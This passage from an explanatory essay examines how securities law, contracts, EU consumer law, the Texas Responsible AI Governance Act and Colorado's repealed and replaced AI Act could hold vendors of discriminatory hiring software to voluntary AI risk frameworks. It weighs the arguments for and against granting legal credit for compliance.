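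Securities law protects investors from false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had falsely said it used clients' data and machine learning to choose investments. Workday's shares trade on Nasdaq, so a false statement that mattered to its share price could bring a similar case. Its 2025 announcement includes the standard warning against relying on forward-looking statements, but that warning would not excuse a false claim to hold a certificate. Courts usually dismiss claims based on general boasts, such as being a leader in responsible AI, because no reasonable investor relies on them.

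A contract can be much more exact. An employer could require a minimum ratio of 0.80 in quarterly tests on its own applicants, access to the results, and a refund if the tool fails. The invented tool would breach that contract on the first day, even if nobody agreed on what fairness means. But only a large customer is likely to get such terms, and the applicant is not a party to them. Contracts can also shift the cost of discrimination from one company to another. From 2027, Colorado will void clauses that claim to indemnify a party, or cover its losses, for its own discriminatory use of automated decisions, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

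EU consumer law comes closest to enforcing a framework itself. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader who claims to be bound by a code of conduct can be misleading consumers if it breaks a commitment in that code. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect what consumers buy. Displaying a trust mark without authorisation is always unfair. These rules could matter for a chatbot sold to the public, but they offer little for hiring software, because the buyer is a business and the applicant buys nothing.

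### Credit for following a framework in Texas and Colorado

Some US legislatures have given companies a legal benefit for following a voluntary framework. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company cannot be found liable if it discovers its violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's profile on generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. It can also avoid liability if it learned of the violation from testing or from someone's feedback, whether or not it follows a framework.

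Read literally, this defence requires the company to discover the violation but not to repair it, though a court might interpret it to require both. A separate rule gives companies 60 days to fix a problem before the state's attorney general can sue. After that, penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that could have been fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that could not. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, except that licensing agencies can impose some follow-up sanctions. Individuals cannot sue under it.

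The vendor of the invented tool would probably never need the defence, because under the Act a disparate impact alone does not prove intent, so the ratio of 0.70 would not establish a violation. The rejected woman might also be unable to use the attorney general's online complaint form. The Act provides the form for consumers, and its definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context.

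Texas also tied its law to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. If the federal government removes something from it, the standard for the Texas defence changes without a vote in Texas.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was a stronger version of the same bargain. It would have required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and it would have given a defence to those that followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent and had found and corrected the violation. The Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it despite what EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) calls "reservations", and he signed a replacement on 14 May 2026.

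The new law eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also removes the credit for following NIST or ISO/IEC 42001, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). The remaining rules cover transparency, documentation and consumer rights for automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, such as those about jobs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that they take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays them. A summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, written before the bill passed, says the bill creates no new right to sue but clarifies how fault is assigned in existing discrimination cases.

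Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the retreat to concern about overregulation, and lists the EU's agreement to delay its own Act as one sign of it. Europe's late standards may have had some influence on Colorado's new law.

Supporters of such credit have a good case. A company that tests its tool and finds a ratio of 0.70 has created evidence against itself, while a competitor that never tested has none. A defence for companies that test their tools and fix the problems they find removes that disadvantage. Smaller firms also get a published guide to what "reasonable care" means, and regulators can spend their time on companies that did nothing.

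The first objection is that NIST's guide is so flexible that it is hard to say what "substantial compliance" with it would exclude. A vendor that set its minimum at 0.65, documented the result and accepted the risk could claim credit for documenting a gap it chose to allow. An ISO certificate is easier to verify, but it would reward the vendor for its procedures, when the applicants object to the outcome.

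Both arguments have force, and which is stronger depends on the details of the law. Colorado's original version was more defensible because it required the company to cure the violation as well as follow a framework. A legislature could require more, for example by giving the credit only to companies that set their limit before testing and show the results to a regulator. It could also apply the credit only to the state's penalty, so that a certificate obtained by the vendor would never block an applicant's own claim.
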